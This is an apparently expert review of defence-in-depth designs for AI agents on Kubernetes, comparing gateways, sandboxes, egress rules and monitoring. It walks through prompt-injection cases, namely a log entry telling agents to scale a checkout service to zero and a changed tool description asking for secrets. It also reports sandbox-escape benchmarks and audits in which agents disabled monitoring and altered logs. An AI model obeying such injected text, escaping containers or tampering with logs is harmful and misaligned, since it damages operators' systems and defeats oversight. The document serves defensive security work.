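| 1. Identity | A separate account for each agent and type of tool server, with short-lived credentials | Kubernetes and the cloud provider's account system | Agents exceeding their user's authority, untraceable actions |
| 2. Authorisation and admission | Limits on what each account may do and on the content of each change | The API server, which handles changes to the cluster | Hijacked goals, harmful arguments, excess authority |
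| 3. Execution isolation | An extra kernel between agent-written code and the machine | The software that runs containers | Untrusted code escaping its container |
| 4. Network | No outgoing connections except to approved hostnames | The cluster's network | Theft of data and credentials |
| 5. Tool mediation | Policy checks on calls and arguments, control of tool versions | A gateway between agents and tool servers | Hijacked goals, harmful arguments, bad tools, runaway actions, impostor agents, untraceable actions |
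| 6. Data and secrets | Secrets kept out of the model's context, a separate agent for untrusted text | Tool servers and the agents' memory | Hijacked goals, theft, poisoned memory |
| 7. Detection | Alerts on unusual activity, automatic termination of suspicious processes | Each machine's kernel, and the logs | Escaping code, runaway actions |

Human approval, spending limits and caps on repeated actions apply across all seven layers.

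In one of Podala Narasimha's examples, an attacker writes a log entry with an instruction for any agent that reads it to reduce an online shop's checkout service to zero running copies. A "reader" agent with read-only tools summarises the log for a "planner" agent that never receives the raw text, much as CaMeL separates its two models. If the planner still proposes zero copies, the gateway denies the call. If the gateway is misconfigured, the API server is supposed to reject the change.

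The sample rule for the API server would probably not provide a second check, because it applies only to accounts in the agents' own section of the cluster, and agents in this design cannot contact the API server. A tool server makes the change for them, under its own account or in the user's name. Podala Narasimha writes elsewhere that such rules should also cover the tool servers' accounts, so the fix is small. An administrator who copied the sample unchanged would wrongly believe that there were two working checks.

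### A tool server that changes after approval

In another example, the organisation approved a third-party tool server months ago, and the server's tool description has since changed. The description now includes an instruction for the agent to read a secret from the cluster's configuration and pass it to the server as an argument. OWASP's guidance on MCP describes this pattern, known as a "rug pull".

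The gateway recorded a hash of the tool's description and argument list when someone approved the tool. The new hash doesn't match, so the gateway quarantines the server until someone reviews the change. If the gateway missed the change, the agent still couldn't obtain the secret, because no tool returns secrets and the agent's account isn't permitted to read them. If the server did receive the secret, network rules would stop it from sending the secret to an arbitrary outside address.

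The description hash would not have caught `postmark-mcp`, whose code changed while its description stayed the same. For code, the design relies on signed container images, each fixed by its own hash. A server with a fixed image would normally keep the same description, so the changed description in the example presumably comes from an update that someone installed or from text the server generates while running. Someone still has to examine each update before approving it.

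The network protection also has a gap. Podala Narasimha describes blocking outgoing traffic by default for agents and sandboxes, but the sample network policy covers only agents. The example assumes the same block on the tool server, so an administrator would have to add it. A tool server that works with an outside service would still need at least one open route.

The design's lists of trusted and untrusted components are similarly incomplete. The trusted components are the gateway, the policy engines and the machines' kernels, and the untrusted ones are the model, retrieved content and agent-written code. Neither list includes the code of approved tool servers, even though these servers hold the credentials.

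Podala Narasimha states that the evaluation is qualitative, with no measured attack success rates, delays or costs. It consists of four walkthroughs like these and a table, based on the author's judgement, that matches threats to layers. The proposed experiments include switching off the upper layers to test whether a lower one stops the attack alone. That test would probably have exposed both the API server rule that doesn't apply and the missing network rule.

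### Limiting a tool whose code has failed

Suppose the designer's office runs its image converter as a tool server in such a cluster. The policy allows the call, the malformed photograph exploits the flawed library, and the attacker gains control of the converter's process. The remaining protections can only reduce R, the set of things that process can do.

**Sandboxes.** An ordinary container shares the machine's kernel, so one kernel flaw can be enough to let an attacker escape. The design offers two stronger options: gVisor, which handles most of a container's system requests instead of passing them to the machine's kernel, and Kata Containers, which gives each workload a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Podala Narasimha uses them for code that agents write, but an administrator can also use them for the converter. The attacker could then reach the client's photograph and a temporary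 folder but not the designer's saved passwords. They could still copy or alter the photograph, or produce an output file that exploits a flaw in the next program to open it.

**Separate credentials.** The office can run the converter without credentials, but an email tool is harder to protect because it needs a key for the mail service. The design gives such keys to the tool server instead of the agent, which works well against prompt injection but leaves the keys exposed to flaws in the tool's code. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the keys in a separate supervisor that uses them only for approved requests, so neither the agent nor its tools can read them. A malicious email tool could not steal the key, but it could still add a hidden recipient to a message if the policy allowed the request.

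**Egress control.** The converter also needs no network access, so it can send the photograph only in its reply to the agent. That reply can contain a prompt injection, which might cause the agent to send the data with another tool. The gateway can remove some suspicious formatting, but Podala Narasimha calls this hygiene, not a boundary. The agent must be able to contact the model provider, so anything in its context can leave that way. The sample policy also lets agents look up any domain name, and a lookup can carry a little data to whoever runs the domain. Limiting lookups to approved names would prevent this.

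**Run-time monitoring.** A converter that starts a command shell or opens a connection is easy to flag, because it should never do either. Tetragon, a monitoring program that works inside the kernel, can kill a process when it tries to open a forbidden file. Monitoring is much less effective when the harm resembles normal work, as with the hidden copies that `postmark-mcp` sent.

Abdollahi and colleagues report that audits of recent incidents found agents that had disabled monitoring and altered logs. Their design keeps the log outside the agent's virtual machine and registers entries in an external ledger, so earlier entries survive if an attacker later takes over the supervisor.

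### Measurements of sandbox protection

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether agents can break out of containers. Each of its 18 tasks had a known type of weakness planted in the container or the software around it, and each model had five attempts per task. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its runs. It did best on the easier weaknesses, such as common configuration mistakes. It succeeded in 40% of its runs at the middle of five difficulty levels and in none at the top two. Within months, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had escaped at least once in every task.

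The later models could generate up to 40 times as much text, so longer attempts may explain some of the improvement. The sandbox stopped responding in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, and Marchand and colleagues note that such a crash would attract attention in real use. The tests show that an organisation cannot count on an agent overlooking a mistake, but they do not show how often agents escape from well-configured, fully updated containers, because every task had a planted weakness.

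*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five sandbox products on one machine, each with its default settings. It checks 14 operating-system features that past exploits had used and 28 places where a sandbox might reveal details of the host machine.

| Product | Type | Risky features reachable (of 14) | Machine details revealed (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 5 | 2 |
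| e2b | Small virtual machine | 7 | 0 |
| microsandbox | Small virtual machine | 11 | 0 |
| Daytona | Container | 11 | 10 |
| arrakis | Small virtual machine | 12 | 1 |

The identical scores of 11 do not mean identical risk, because code in microsandbox reaches a separate kernel inside the virtual machine, whereas code in Daytona reaches the kernel that the whole machine uses. A reachable feature also may not be exploitable. Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to combine their measurements into one ranking, which seems right.

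Daytona's result partly reflects its developers' choice to always start containers in a privileged mode, which prevents administrators from adding several standard protections. The label "sandbox" is therefore weak evidence of how well a product confines code.

### When layers fail together

The usual argument for several layers multiplies their chances of failure. Suppose three layers miss an attack with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements. If the failures are independent, all three layers miss the attack with probability

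0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002,

or once in 500 attacks. Now suppose that in 5% of attacks a single fault defeats all three layers, and that they fail independently otherwise. The probability becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.002 ≈ 0.052,

which is about 26 times higher. Adding a fourth layer that misses 10% of attacks would barely help, because the result would still be about 0.050. Halving the common cause to 2.5% would reduce it to about 0.027. Once a common cause dominates, removing it is worth more than adding another layer.

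An attacker can also try again. Assuming that the outcome of one attempt doesn't affect the others, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is about 4% if the layers are independent and about 66% with the common cause.

Software engineers have known for decades that they need evidence before treating failures as independent. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, then ran every version on a million test inputs. The versions were individually reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, far more than independence would predict. Programmers working separately had made similar mistakes on the difficult parts of the problem.

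A gateway, a network rule and a sandbox differ more than 27 versions of one program do, so their failures may overlap less. But the same administrator often configures all three, with the same idea of what could go wrong. In Podala Narasimha's design, the sample rules for the gateway and the API server both forbid reducing a service to exactly zero copies. A call that cut the checkout service from fifty copies to one would pass both, and customers might still be unable to pay. In production, only the person asked to approve the change could then prevent it.

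The kernel is another shared point of failure. The design's sample network rules and process monitoring both run in each machine's kernel. A tool that escaped an ordinary container and took over that kernel could disable the container's isolation, the network rules and the monitoring on that machine at once. A gateway on the same machine would also be exposed, so it makes sense to run it on a different one.

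Abdollahi and colleagues designed Airlock to remove this dependence. The agent and its tools run in one virtual machine, and the supervisor that enforces the rules runs in another. The processor's hardware and firmware isolate the two virtual machines, even if an attacker controls the agent's kernel or the host machine. All file and network requests must go through the supervisor. This protection still depends on the processor, its firmware and the supervisor's own code. It doesn't cover harmful actions that the policy permits, and it doesn't cover every timing channel.

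Marchand and colleagues ran each test container inside a virtual machine. During development, two of the unintended escapes used default login credentials left in that virtual machine, a problem the researchers fixed before running the main tests. The outer layer was a sound idea, but this routine configuration mistake had given the agents a way around the container's protections.

### What more layers cost

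For many agents, the delay is small compared with the time the model takes. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on a Kubernetes deployment for healthcare, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a connection, while a model's response takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. Reading files in sequence takes 20% to 40% longer with gVisor. Airlock's prototype loses less than 15% of file performance and adds less than 15% to the delay of short network messages, but its network throughput falls by 51% to 70%. The prototype ran on a development board that only approximates the intended hardware.

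*Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and small virtual machines can be too much machinery for a script that runs for 50 milliseconds. Sandboxes can also get in the way of ordinary work, and a user whose agent keeps failing inside a sandbox may well turn the sandbox off. *SideKernel* (2026) ran five sandboxes through 23 tests of what a coding agent needs to do. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel itself passed 19, and the other three passed 12. SideKernel's developers wrote the comparison, and some of the lower-scoring products have a different purpose.

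The design's complexity is a drawback. Podala Narasimha acknowledges that it produces many policies in different tools, which can become inconsistent over time. The work of running it also varies by cloud provider. Google's Kubernetes service has a managed sandbox and network rules based on hostnames. Amazon's had neither in late 2026, so its customers had to install and update these parts themselves.

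A small office can avoid much of this by choosing protections for each tool. The image converter needs a sandbox without credentials or network access, but it has little need for a system that exchanges identity tokens between agents. Microsoft similarly says its full toolkit may be excessive for simple uses.

Every layer also adds code that someone must trust. *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) includes sandboxes, the programs that pass on tool calls and the stores of secrets in the trusted computing base. Security software can be compromised, as the malicious LiteLLM release showed. Sandboxes also have flaws. Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, which run small virtual machines, both had flaws published in 2026 that could help code escape to the host.

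A sandbox that keeps hostile code away from most of the kernel is nevertheless probably worth the code it adds. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 11 published vulnerabilities over 24 months in the five sandbox engines they studied, compared with about 3,500 in the Linux kernel. The ratio overstates the difference in risk, because the kernel is far larger and more closely studied, and many of its flaws would not help code escape.

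That benefit depends on updates. The engines' developers usually released a fix on the day they announced the flaw, but the products built on those engines took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt new versions. An administrator should check which engine version a sandbox runs.

Podala Narasimha's work doesn't measure whether the design reduces approval fatigue. The design should reduce interruptions, because agents can read freely and prepare proposed changes without asking, and they need approval mainly for direct changes to production. But people must still review the proposals, and they can get tired of that too. Each approval covers one exact call and then expires, so the agent can't reuse it for something else. Podala Narasimha suggests measuring how many approvals each incident requires and how long they take.

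False confidence may be the most serious drawback, because an organisation that believes it has seven layers may give its agents more authority. Microsoft's toolkit can show an agent as "governed" when no rules are loaded. Andronchik and Lokhmakov give another example, the engine libkrun. It had no published vulnerabilities, but it also had no public programme of automated testing to find them, so they treat its safety as unmeasured. The best remedy is to test each layer with the others switched off, which shows whether it works.

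### What vendors and governments recommend

Most official advice supports several layers but differs on how much attention to give the tool's own code. Microsoft recommends four layers: filters for the model's inputs and outputs, a policy on actions, checks in the application, and isolation by the operating system and network. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* goes further on tools. It recommends making a tool available only after a documented security review, and recording the tool's exact version and the review's expiry date.

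AWS also describes five levels of maturity, with a policy that denies calls by default at level four and consistent egress controls for MCP servers at level five. Podala Narasimha starts by blocking outgoing traffic. That seems the better order for a tool like the converter, which never needs a network connection, so denying it one takes little work.

National cyber agencies are more cautious about using agents at all. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in allied countries, recommends defence in depth, isolation and human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. Insurance Business' *Five Eyes warning* adds that the guidance recommends keeping higher-risk agents in separate domains. On its website, the directorate tells organisations to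 introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. Its July advice includes checking third-party tools and their dependencies before deployment, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

According to Marchand and colleagues, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises that a sandbox should be at least a virtual machine, with a restricted container inside it.

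The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has moved more slowly. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) describes NIST's plan to adapt its catalogue of security controls to AI, including single-agent and multi-agent systems. NIST then asked the public about agent security. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report that respondents widely agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting.

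| Organisation | Main protections | Advice on the tool's own code |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Model filters, action policy, application checks, system and network isolation | No separate layer, though its toolkit can verify plugin signatures |
| AWS | Policy checks, input checks, human approval, rate limits, egress controls | Security review, pinned version, expiry date |
| OWASP | Measures organised by type of risk | A component list for each MCP server, checks for changed descriptions |
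| National cyber agencies | Strict privileges, isolation, monitoring, human approval | Checks on tools and dependencies before deployment |
| NIST | Planned controls for single agents and groups of agents | Planned controls for secure development by AI developers |

None of these organisations gives measurements of how much each layer reduces successful attacks, so their agreement is based more on shared experience with other software than on evidence about agents.

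### Gaps in research on defences

Published research covers some threats far better than others. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers by seven parts of an agent system and four timescales, from attacks within one model response to those that build up over many sessions. Seven of the 28 combinations had no published defence, though researchers had documented attacks in three of these. The combinations without a defence included slow attacks through the wider ecosystem, which includes MCP servers and other third-party components.

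No benchmark in the survey tested attacks that build up across sessions or wait for a trigger. A tool that behaves well for months before changing is hard to study in single-session tests. Chu also argues that a protection in one part of the system cannot detect an attack confined to another. This applies to the image converter, where the gateway cannot detect a flaw in the image library.

The empty combinations may partly reflect which papers Chu included. The survey has only 18 papers specifically on defences and excludes most industry reports, and Chu alone assigned papers to the grid. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covered a shorter period and found 60 defence methods among 128 papers. Practical measures can also exist before researchers study them. For example, the hashes in Podala Narasimha's gateway defend against slow changes to tools,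 although nobody has measured how well they do this.

Kim and colleagues find that most earlier research concentrated on particular attacks, mainly prompt injection, or on single components. They argue that protecting components one at a time cannot secure the whole system. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists run-time monitoring and verification among the open problems, especially for rare events. If a tool fails only on one malformed photograph, for example, a monitor may have no earlier example of that failure to compare it with.
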